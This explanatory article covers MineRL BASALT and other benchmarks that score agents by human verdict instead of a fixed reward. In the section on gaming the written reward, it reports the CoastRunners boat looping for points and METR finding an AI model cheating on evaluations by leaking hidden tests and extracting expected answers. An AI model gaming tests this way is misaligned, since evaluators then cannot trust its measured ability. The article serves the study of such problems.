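# Benchmarks that judge learning agents by human verdict instead of a fixed reward

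## Reward functions, human judgement and the Minecraft test bed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. A programmer normally writes the rule for that reward before training starts, and researchers normally use the same rule afterwards to measure what the program has learned. For some tasks nobody can write such a rule, although most people could tell by watching whether the task was done well. Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard tests, for these tasks, in which people watch recordings of a program and decide how well it did. One is MineRL BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, which consists of four tasks in the video game Minecraft. Its organisers have run it as a competition twice and published the judges' verdicts.

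### A small example: chopping trees

*MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) introduced a large collection of recorded Minecraft play and a handful of test tasks. The simplest task, Treechop, has all the parts of the standard set-up. The agent is the program that observes and chooses actions, and the environment is the game it acts in. The agent starts in a forest with an iron axe. At each step it receives an observation, which in Treechop is an image of 64 by 64 pixels (MineRL documentation, *General Information*). The agent then picks an action, such as walking forward or swinging the axe, and the environment returns the next image and a reward. The reward is 1 for each unit of wood the agent obtains and 0 otherwise. Each run is called an episode, and it ends when the agent has 64 units or time runs out.

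The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it to make high-reward actions more likely. The reward function is the formula that produces the rewards. If r(t) is the reward at step t, the total for an episode is R = r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T), where T is the last step. In Treechop, R is the amount of wood the agent collects, up to 64. An agent that collects 40 units has done better than one that collects 30, and nobody needs to watch them to compare the two.

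The reward function here provides the numbers used to adjust the policy during training and the score afterwards. Human judgement can replace it in either role alone.

### Human judgement in training and in scoring

Researchers call it learning from human feedback when people supply the training signal. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposal for the first BASALT contest, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) use "feedback" to mean any information about what the designer wants. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes information people provide before the agent has done anything.

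A demonstration is feedback in this broad sense. It records what was on screen and which keys and mouse movements a person used at each moment while doing the task. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation, without a reward function.

A paired comparison is a different kind of information. A person watches two agents attempt the same task and gives a verdict on which did it better, with a draw allowed. To train on such verdicts, researchers need a link between a verdict and a reward. Shah and colleagues give a common one, which they suggest as a cheap way of simulating a human judge on Treechop:

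P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two episodes, and β sets how reliably the simulated judge picks the higher one. If β is 0, the judge picks at random. If β is 0.1, an episode with 40 units of wood wins against one with 30 about 73% of the time, and if β is 1, it almost always wins.

Training a reward model uses the same kind of formula in reverse, to infer unknown rewards from known verdicts. Training adjusts a network that assigns a number to each recording until its numbers make those verdicts probable. The network's output can then replace a hand-written reward while the agent trains.

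Scoring can also rely on a person choosing the better of two videos. BASALT feeds the judges' verdicts into TrueSkill, a system that estimates competitors' skill from match results, to produce a ranking. The submitted policies do not learn from those verdicts.

So an agent may be trained one way and scored the other. Shah and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers usually trained agents on human feedback and then tested them by how much they earned from a fixed reward function, the opposite direction from BASALT. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a team called WinOrGoHome that entered two agents for the same task, finding a diamond in Minecraft. A program scored both agents, though one learned from rewards and the other, in a track with stricter rules, learned only by imitating recorded human play.

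*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2022 BASALT competition, team GoUp wrote scripts for the parts of each task that a person could spell out and used machine learning for the rest, such as detecting animals in the image. Team KAIROS trained a reward model on people's paired comparisons and combined it with imitation of demonstrations. Human judges scored both teams from videos, and the rules allowed any method. A good BASALT score is therefore evidence that an agent's behaviour looked good to people, but not, by itself, that learning from human feedback produced that behaviour. The organisers knew this and offered separate research prizes for interesting methods instead of banning scripts.

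Even the preferences used in training need not come from people. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team, NotYourRL, that ran short of time and generated its comparisons by rule. The rules always ranked clips of human demonstrators above clips of the agent, and clips of the agent above clips of a policy acting at random. They also ranked later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve, and the team left the reward model's contribution out of its final entry. In this case, the team could infer very little about what human judges would think of the agent from how accurately the reward model predicted the labels.

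### Minecraft and the MineRL software

Minecraft can support both kinds of scoring because the game sets no single goal and players choose their own. Its world is made of blocks about a metre across, which players can dig out, carry and put down elsewhere. The game generates each world from a number called the seed, so organisers can use the same seed to start two agents in identical worlds and compare what they do.

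The land divides into biomes, regions with their own terrain and vegetation, such as forest, plains or desert. Some contain villages, which are clusters of houses and other buildings with computer-controlled inhabitants called villagers. The game generates villages along with the rest of the landscape. The style of the buildings depends on the biome, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) point out in *BEDD*, a dataset of recorded play and human verdicts from BASALT. A house that suits a desert village may look out of place in a snowy forest.

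Minecraft players also craft items by combining materials, and most useful items require others first. Players turn logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table. They use these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for a better pickaxe, and continue in this way to iron and diamonds. Guss and colleagues counted 371 items and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover the whole hierarchy.

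The MineRL software connects learning programs to Minecraft. It began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University, and MineRL's *Towards AI in Minecraft* lists its main components as a dataset with over 60 million frames of recorded human play and a Python package. The package presents Minecraft through Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning in which the researcher's code sends an action and gets back an observation. Minecraft advances in steps called ticks, 20 per second, and the agent chooses one action per tick, so it makes 14,400 choices in twelve minutes of play.

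In the version BASALT has used since 2022, the agent sees and acts roughly as a player does. According to the later edition of MineRL's *General Information*, the observation is a colour image of 640 by 360 pixels, and an action is a set of 23 on-off controls, such as walking, jumping, attacking and opening the inventory, plus two numbers that turn the camera up or down and left or right. The on-off controls alone allow more than eight million combinations per tick, though many make no sense. To craft something, the agent has to open a menu and move the mouse to the right place.

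In earlier versions, crafting was a single ready-made action, which Kanervisto and colleagues note a programmer could trigger with one if-then statement. According to MineRL's version history, the 2021 competitions ran on Minecraft 1.11.2, while BASALT 2022 ran on Minecraft 1.16.5 without automatic crafting. Agents in the two BASALT competitions therefore played slightly different games, even on tasks with the same names.

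### A diamond and a house

Agents see pixels, but the software that runs the test can also read the state of the game. A program check is code that reads this state, such as the contents of the inventory, and decides whether a condition holds. The 2021 diamond competition relied entirely on such checks. The agent started with nothing in a random world, and an episode ended when it obtained a diamond, died, or reached 18,000 steps (fifteen minutes). It earned a fixed reward the first time it obtained each of twelve items. The rewards doubled at each stage up to the iron pickaxe: 1 for a log, 2 for planks, 4 each for a stick and a crafting table, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 16 for stone, 32 each for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 128 for an iron ingot and 256 for an iron pickaxe. The diamond was worth 1,024.

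The twelve rewards add up to 1,571, and an entry's score was its average over 100 episodes. The organisers made the scale steep so that an agent that sometimes got close to a diamond would outrank one that reliably gathered wood. WinOrGoHome's reward-trained agent averaged 645.55 and found 21 diamonds in its 100 episodes, so diamonds account for about 215 points of that average. MineRL's documentation for a later variant of the task lists the same rewards, plus 2,048 for crafting a diamond shovel.

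A program can settle whether an agent held a diamond at the end, but people can still dispute the conditions of the test. According to the BEDD paper, developers had claimed to solve the diamond task with many techniques by 2023, often after giving the agent the full game state, building in human knowledge through simplified actions, or making the game easier.

In the hardest BASALT task, the agent must build a house "in the style of the village without damaging the village", according to the MineRL documentation. It must build in an appropriate place and then turn around slowly so that the walls and roof are visible. The agent has twelve minutes, 64 units each of 28 materials, and two stone tools.

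Suppose a programmer tried to write a check for this. Counting blocks would be easy. So would comparing the materials with those of the local village, and the documentation even points participants to a guide to village blueprints. But the BEDD paper reprints the instructions for the contractors who recorded the demonstrations, and these say that an exact copy of an existing house is not necessary and that slight deviations in the same style are more interesting. A check that compared the building with a blueprint would give top marks to something the organisers wanted less. Damage is no simpler. The contractors could reshape the ground to make space, but they were not to break existing houses or farms, take animals from pens or attack villagers, so a count of altered village blocks would confuse landscaping with vandalism. The programmer could add a rule for each of these cases and would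 still have to define an "appropriate" place. (What happens when agents train against a rule with gaps in it, which researchers call specification gaming, is a large part of the case for human judges.)

Code can still detect that something resembles a house, and Guss and colleagues' dataset already included automatic markers for the moment when a player had built a "house-like structure". But programmers do not know how to write a check for whether the house belongs in this particular village, though people can judge that easily.

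Milani and colleagues use "fuzzy" for tasks of this kind, which people can recognise as done well or badly but cannot easily define in code. Fuzzy tasks are not necessarily difficult. The contractors took about six and a half minutes on average to build a village house and about one minute to find a cave, both BASALT tasks. Finding a diamond is easy to define in code, but no entrant managed it in the MineRL competitions of 2019 and 2020.

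### Timeline

BASALT was developed alongside the diamond competitions and used the same software. Both were part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. BASALT's four tasks have stayed the same: find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, pen a pair of animals, and build a village house.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Shah and colleagues publish the BASALT proposal, with a planned start on 7 July and a submission deadline of 15 October |
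| December 2021 | NeurIPS 2021, which hosts the first competition |
| 2022 | Second competition, with a new emphasis on adapting VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing Minecraft |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | Human judges compare the agents from the second competition |
| December 2023 | Milani and colleagues publish BEDD, which turns the competition tasks into a standing benchmark with recorded human play and over 3,000 paired comparisons |

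## Why a fixed reward can be the wrong test

Nobody has written a good formula for the village house. Supporters of human judging also argue that a formula can mislead researchers even on tasks where one exists and looks sensible, and their best-known example is a boat race.

### Gaming the written reward

In the video game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the boat race quickly and ahead of the other players. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The trained agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, but its average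 score was 20% higher than that of human players, without needing to finish the race.

This is specification gaming, because the agent scored well on the written objective without doing what its author intended. It outscored people on the benchmark, but anyone watching the video would have disagreed that it was better at racing. In their account of the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues trace the problem to designers treating the reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designers want.

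DeepMind (2020) classes the boat's behaviour as a mistake in reward shaping, which means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns more easily. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall unless the extra rewards are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some quantity attached to the agent's position, such as its distance along the track. A boat would then gain points by driving forward and lose the same number by driving back, so a full circle would add up to zero (ignoring the discount that many systems apply to later rewards). The CoastRunners targets instead gave the boat points again on every lap.

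A better formula was available, and an even simpler one would have scored boats by finishing position. CoastRunners is good evidence that competent people can pick a bad formula without noticing. It is weaker evidence for using human judges, because code can easily check the result of a race.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when an imperfect reward formula is still safe to optimise. It calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected total under one while lowering it under the other. When the agent can choose from all stochastic policies, which may pick actions partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. A benchmark compares a finite number of submitted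 agents, so the first result does not rule out every fixed score. But a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot directly check whether the substitute is safe.

The problem persists a decade after the boat race. In June 2025 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported increasingly clear examples of systems trying to cheat on its tasks. A year later it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code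 that detailed the expected answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run in the same set-up, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
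| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, from one model and one set of runs. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged the model not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

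Fixed scores still have some advantages. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2016 post that easily measured stand-ins for a goal often work well. When one fails, researchers can rerun the episode, find the flaw and fix it, and the corrected rule then applies equally to every later agent. But somebody first has to notice the failure. Nothing in OpenAI's score for the boat showed a problem, and METR's number is only as good as its detection of cheating. Human judges would have caught the boat at once, but an agent can also do things that look right on video but are wrong.

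### Environments that leak the goal

Researchers often scored agents trained on human feedback with fixed rewards from environments built for ordinary reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues object in their 2021 proposal that an agent can learn what to do from such an environment itself. In many Atari games, an agent gets stuck or dies unless it takes the actions that lead to winning. A method could therefore score well there while learning very little from human feedback.

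They cite two experiments. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any reward from the game. The agents earned a reward for being surprised instead. A network predicts what the agent will observe next, given what it observes now and the action it takes, and the reward is

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

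so situations the network predicts badly pay the most. In practice the network predicts a compressed version of the image, because predicting raw pixels worked badly.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, seeking the unpredictable is close to playing for points. The more bricks the ball hits, the more complicated and harder to predict the remaining pattern becomes. Losing the last life resets the bricks to a pattern the agent has seen many times and can easily predict, so the agent tries to stay alive. The researchers had also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it reveals even more about how to score well. With that signal, a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout.

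Shah and colleagues summarise the result as showing that curious agents "tend to get high ground-truth reward in Atari", but the study's figures are more modest. The two main versions of the agent collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent, which is a low bar, in 75% and 70% of the Atari games. In some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score, but in others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random.

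The second experiment uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied a form of imitation learning that trains two networks against each other, the agent's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the agent's moves from the demonstrator's and gives each move a number D between 0 and 1. The agent earns −log(1 − D) at each step, so it earns more when the discriminator classifies its moves as the demonstrator's.

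The team then trained an agent without demonstrations and fixed D at 0.5 for every move, so the reward was log 2 at every step regardless of what the agent did. The agent could earn more only by making the episode last longer, which on Hopper means not falling over. It still scored about 1,000 points on the environment's real reward, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which did learn from demonstrations. A researcher who saw only the 1,000 points might have concluded that the imitation method had learned something from people.

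The same reward can also push an agent toward the wrong behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two positions and a goal. From position 1 the agent can move to position 2, and from there it can either go back or reach the goal, which ends the episode. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, the reward is about 0.3 for the first move, about 0.477 for the final move and about zero for the move back. If a reward counts 1% less for each step of delay, the direct route gives a total of 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477, or about 0.77. Going back once before finishing gives a higher total of 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477, or about 1.06.

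This is the same loop as in CoastRunners, but here the reward came from demonstrations, which OpenAI's 2016 post had suggested as one way to avoid the problem. The problem also occurred outside toy examples. When a simulated robot arm had to finish as fast as possible, this version of the method failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. The team fixed it by having the system also learn a reward for the end of the episode.

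These experiments are a good reason to choose test environments more carefully, but they are weak evidence about who should do the scoring. A person watching Hopper would probably also prefer a robot that stays upright to one that falls over, so human judges would give the constant-reward agent credit too. Researchers can keep a fixed score and measure how much the environment reveals about the goal, by running an agent with a constant or curiosity reward and reporting its result next to the others. The BASALT organisers instead moved to Minecraft's open world, where surviving reveals little about the designer's goal. They also changed the scoring, but only the change of environment answers this objection.

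### Tuning on the test reward

Researchers training an agent must choose settings that the training process does not set, such as the size of the network, how fast it learns and when to stop. They usually try several combinations and keep the best. If the environment has a reward function, they can use it to pick the best combination, even when the method being tested does not use a reward.

*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation (2024)* documents the practice in detail for methods that learn to control two robot arms from demonstrations. The researchers gave each method 200 demonstrations and used a program to search for high-scoring settings. To score each combination of settings, they evaluated the agent at ten evenly spaced points during training, averaged the reward over ten attempts at each point, and took the highest of the ten averages.

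This is a reasonable way to compare methods, since they all get the same help, but it is a poor guide to how they would do on a task without a formula, where that help isn't available. A team tuning a house-building agent the same way would have to judge 100 attempts for each combination of settings. At twelve minutes each, that is up to 20 hours of video per combination.

How much the help is worth varies by method. In the robot-arm comparison, other settings performed about as well as the chosen ones for the methods based on behavioural cloning, so a team choosing blindly might have lost little. Other methods are at greater risk. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning (2024)* examines "blind model selection", or choosing among versions of an agent without access to the true reward. The obvious substitute is the reward the agent has learned to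 pursue. On three simulated robots (Hopper, Ant and Walker2d), this learned reward rose and then fell over three million steps of training, and the true reward did not follow the same pattern. This is probably because the network providing the learned reward became more accurate during training, so the agent's later behaviour was scored more strictly. A researcher who kept the version with the highest learned reward could easily have kept the wrong one.

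The paper proposes a different measure, relative return, which tracked the true reward well in every environment tested. But the researchers could establish this only because they had a true reward to compare it with. Anyone who develops methods for tasks without a reward formula needs some tasks that have one, at least to check whether the methods work.

Human scoring does not rule out tuning on the test either. The 2021 BASALT competition had an online leaderboard with human evaluations, and Shah and colleagues wrote in the proposal that participants should be optimising for how the judges would rate their agents. Human scoring does make tuning harder, because people have to judge an agent each time its developers want a score. Organisers could get much of the same benefit with a fixed score by keeping the formula hidden and applying it only to final entries.

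### Passing the tests and failing review

Software allows a more direct comparison because automatic tests and human review are both routine there. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Many benchmarks for AI agents replace the maintainers' review with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right output.

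METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automated test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, and passed them 38% of the time on average, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none that the projects could merge without further work.

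Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests anyway, so the evidence for a gap comes only from the four that passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or related errors, and one did not correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four ready to merge. METR's own staff did the reviewing, and it calls the time estimates very rough.

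The tests covered only part of what maintainers want. The agent was not gaming them in these runs, since it could not see them, and METR excluded several attempts in which it had found the human solution online.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeats the comparison on a larger scale with actual maintainers. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects that agents solve by passing unit tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The models dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each submission.

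The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model with 34% of its submissions accepted gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68, or 50%. Averaged over the five models, the automatic score was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate on this adjusted scale, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem.

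Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had an estimated time horizon of about 50 minutes under the automatic tests but about 8 minutes under the maintainers' verdicts. METR considers the size of this gap better established than either estimate. It found only weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

The gap could be smaller in practice. The agents got one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR suspects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the old human changes and gone easier on them, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. However, METR asked the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

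Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. METR's maintainers reviewed a small group of submissions that had failed the automatic tests. The submissions covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. METR did not choose the group at random, so this result does not establish how common the error is.

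### What fixed scores still do well

These cases do not show how often fixed scores fail in general. OpenAI wrote about CoastRunners because it went wrong, and the two METR reviews together cover five software projects. The cases also do not show that human scoring does better, because none of them checks both methods against an independent standard. METR's larger study takes the maintainers' verdict as the standard, but those maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

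Shah and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can recreate a human-judged score exactly, because different people may judge the same pair of videos differently, though repeating the exercise should give similar results. Judges may also overlook things that matter or give too much weight to things that don't. The organisers did not see this as a major problem for a competition, since everyone was trying to please the same judges. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether the agent can do the task. A fixed rule gives the same recording the same score every time, and its only biases are those its author wrote into it. It is also fast because, as METR notes, automatic tests can score each new system without anyone reviewing its work.

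These advantages matter most when the formula covers the whole goal. Shah and colleagues list Go, Dota and StarCraft as domains with a well-defined reward. In these games, the rules already decide who wins. The MineRL diamond task comes close to this, as would a race scored by finishing position. Fixed scores also help answer narrower questions, such as whether a change to a training method made an agent worse at something it could already do.

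For partly checkable tasks, researchers can use both automatic tests and human judgment. In METR's 2026 study, automatic tests screened the submissions first, and maintainers reviewed only code that had passed, apart from a small check for wrongly rejected solutions.

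## How human-judged Minecraft benchmarks are designed

BASALT has no automatic test for any of its four main tasks. The organisers described each task in a few sentences of plain English. According to the 2021 competition page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, competitors and judges got the same description. The organisers then had to decide what the judges would watch, what to ask them, and how much freedom to give the competitors.

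### The four tasks

| Task | What the agent has to do | Where it starts, and with what | Time limit | What is hard to put into code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Look for a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode once inside | Plains, with nothing | 3 minutes | What counts as a cave |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | Mountains, with a water bucket, 20 blocks of cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes | Whether the waterfall and the picture look good |
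| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | A village, with 64 fences, 64 gates and three kinds of animal food | 5 minutes | Whether the agent harmed the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place and without harming the village, then show it from all sides | A village, with materials for several biomes and two stone tools | 12 minutes | Style and location |

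The instructions and time limits come from the competition text that Milani and colleagues reprint in their account of the 2022 contest, and the starting items come from MineRL's documentation.

Shah and colleagues meant FindCave to be the easiest of the four tasks, but it is harder to check with a program than it looks. A program that tested whether the agent was below ground with rock overhead could also pass an agent that dug a hole and stood in it, which the instructions forbid. The program would then have to distinguish dug holes from natural ones, and natural holes from caves. Team GoUp ran into a similar problem when it trained an image detector for the 2022 contest. Its members labelled 10,000 pictures by hand, with separate labels for "cave" and "hole".

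Code can easily check much of the animal pen task by counting the animals, confirming that they are all of one kind and detecting a gate. Harm to the village is harder to check because a program would have to know each animal's history. The agent may kill a chicken that strays into its pen of cows, but it may not take cows from a pen that was already in the village. The organisers also had to choose the test worlds for this task carefully, since the software can start an agent in a snowy region with no animals.

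In MakeWaterfall, people judge whether the agent made a waterfall, which is a question of fact, and how good its photograph is, which is a question of taste. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ends the episode counts as its photograph. An agent can photograph a natural waterfall instead of making one. In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues describe a simple agent, trained by behavioural cloning, that learned to go near waterfalls but did not usually create one. Placing water makes up a tiny fraction of what people do in the demonstrations, so the agent had few examples to copy. A program that only checked the final image for falling water would have passed this agent.

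### Judging one waterfall

Before a match between two agents on MakeWaterfall in the 2022 competition, the organisers ran and recorded both agents. The two videos in a match always came from the same seed, so neither agent got a better cliff by luck.

Milani and colleagues' BEDD paper reproduces the page shown to the judges, who were paid online workers familiar with Minecraft. When a judge opens the page, the software picks one of the four tasks at random, then picks the pair of videos that should do most to settle the ranking. The judge reads the task description and can watch example videos, with notes on why they are good. The two videos to compare appear side by side, under the headings "Left Player" and "Right Player".

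The judge first answers whether each player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at a waterfall that a player had built. An agent that photographs a natural waterfall fails both tests. The judge then decides which player moved more efficiently, chose a better location, took a better picture and seemed more human-like. The possible answers are left, right, draw and not applicable. If neither player built a waterfall, the judge should choose "draw" for location.

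At the end of the form, the judge must decide which player was better overall, with a draw again allowed, and justify the choice in at least 100 characters. The justifications for this task averaged 218 characters, or about 39 words.

Only the overall verdict counts towards the ranking. The organisers added the other questions to help judges decide and to help teams understand why their agents did badly. Shah and colleagues admitted in the proposal that this is a partial fix, since judges may also react to things the questions don't cover.

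Human judges can rank agents that all fail, which is useful when a task is still too hard for most of them. One judge wrote that the player on the left could not even climb the side of a mountain, while the one on the right also failed the task but at least seemed to know how to move around. A program that checked for a waterfall would have given both agents zero. But an agent can win many matches without ever making a waterfall, so anyone who wants to know whether it can do the task also needs the answers to the direct questions.

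The form also mistakenly told judges that a player takes the picture by throwing a snowball. Agents ended an episode that way in 2021, but by 2022 they pressed the Escape key instead. A judge who took the text literally would have looked for a throw that didn't happen, although the direct question about the end of the video still made sense.

The forms for the other tasks have the same layout. For BuildVillageHouse, the only direct question is whether the player harmed the village. The judge then compares the two players on seven points:

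- the location of the house
- how much the structure looks like a house
- how well the player avoided or removed unnecessary blocks
- whether the blocks match those in other village houses
- how well the house fits the style of the village
- how good the house looks
- how human-like the player seemed

This list is the closest BASALT comes to defining a good village house. The organisers did not have to define "style" or "good-looking" because they left both to the judge. Milani and colleagues suggest checking that the answers are sensible by looking at an agent that acts at random, which should do badly on everything except harm. An agent that gets very little done is unlikely to wreck a village, so a low harm score alone does not show skill.

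### Rules and retraining

The MineRL diamond competitions restricted teams' methods to stop them from building their own knowledge of the game into their agents, while BASALT allowed almost any method. Shah and colleagues argued in the proposal that people building AI systems in the real world face no such restrictions, and they wanted BASALT to match real-world conditions as closely as possible. Under AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* for 2022, a team could even hard-code how the agent moved around.

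This made the contest easier to run. Any way of doing the task counted as progress, and participants asked Shah and colleagues very few questions about the rules in 2021. The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks in the final score would still encourage general methods over single-task scripts, but GoUp won in 2022 with partly scripted agents.

Teams could not take information from inside the Minecraft simulator. AIcrowd's 2021 page gives the examples of the distance to the nearest tree and a list of all the blocks around the agent, which a machine in the real world would have to infer from what it sees. The ban also covered training. In the proposal's example, a team may not use the game's internal data to reward an agent for being in a village, even if the finished agent uses only images. Without this rule, teams could have gone back to writing reward functions based on the game's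 hidden data.

In 2021, agents received an image and a list of what they were carrying and holding, according to the older edition of MineRL's *General Information*. From 2022, they received only the image. For the 2023 benchmark, Milani and colleagues let developers read other information from the environment during development, as long as the agent acts on pixels alone.

The organisers tested agents in worlds with different seeds from the training worlds, so an agent could not succeed by memorising where the nearest cave was. Milani and colleagues published eleven test seeds for each task in the BEDD paper, though their account of the 2022 contest mentions ten. Anyone can now record a new agent in the same worlds as earlier agents and ask judges to compare the videos. But the seeds are no longer secret, so the benchmark relies on developers not to train in those worlds.

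Each team submitted its trained agents and the code that produced them. The organisers read the code of the leading entries and used it to retrain the agents, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. In 2022 they did this on a machine with 12 processor cores and one graphics card. Retraining was a check for cheating, and the retrained agents did not compete. A team might, for example, have used far more computing than the rules allowed and submitted different code to hide it. If the retrained agents were significantly worse than the submitted ones and the team had no good explanation, the organisers would disqualify it. They did not have to disqualify anyone in 2021.

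The limits also kept the cost of retraining reasonable. Shah and colleagues wanted to reward methods that use people's time efficiently, rather than whoever could train the largest network with the most feedback.

The ten-hour limit covered only feedback that people gave while the agent was training, and none of the top teams in 2021 used any. Team KAIROS, which won that year, relied partly on an image classifier trained on about 82,000 images that people had labelled, and this labelling did not count towards the limit. The limit is therefore a poor measure of how much human effort went into an entry. The set-up may also have discouraged teams from using the feedback. Contractors gave it over a remote connection, sometimes after a wait of several hours, and AIcrowd warned that they might find it hard to play Minecraft well that way. This made live demonstrations risky, though comparing two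 videos should have been easier.

The organisers also limited file size. In both years, they deleted files larger than 30 MB before retraining, and the 2022 rules also capped a team's own data at 30 MB in total. Otherwise a team could have trained an agent elsewhere for months, uploaded it and used the four days only to refine it. Most videos in the BEDD dataset run at about 4 megabits per second, so 30 MB holds about one minute of recorded play. The cap did not apply to the organisers' own demonstrations or OpenAI's VPT models, which were already on the machine. Teams could also upload other public models that dated from before July 2022 and had not been trained on Minecraft, but these models counted towards the 30 MB.

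### Changes between 2021 and 2023

| | 2021 competition | 2022 competition | 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Image of 64 by 64 pixels, plus its inventory and the item in its hand | Image of 640 by 360 pixels | As in 2022 |
| Controls | Simplified, with single actions for steps such as equipping an item | Keyboard and mouse, much as for a person | As in 2022 |
| Ending an episode | Throw a snowball | Press Escape | Press Escape |
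| Ready-trained Minecraft model | None | VPT | VPT, in the example code |
| Task with a reward function | None | ObtainDiamondShovel, in a separate introductory track | ObtainDiamondShovel, as a fifth task |
| Limits on training | Four days of computing, ten hours of live feedback | Same as in 2021 | None |

Removing ready-made crafting actions made some tasks harder. In BuildVillageHouse, the agent gets logs but no planks or doors, so it has to navigate the crafting menu to make a door.

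The new image size also fixed a mismatch between training and test images. In 2021, agents worked from tiny images, but judges watched the videos at normal resolution so that they would not have to squint. For the test, the software therefore produced a large image and shrank it for the agent, and the result differed slightly from the small images that most agents had trained on. A person would not notice the difference, but AIcrowd warned that it could disrupt a neural network. Teams could avoid the risk by training on shrunken images too, but this took two to three times as long.

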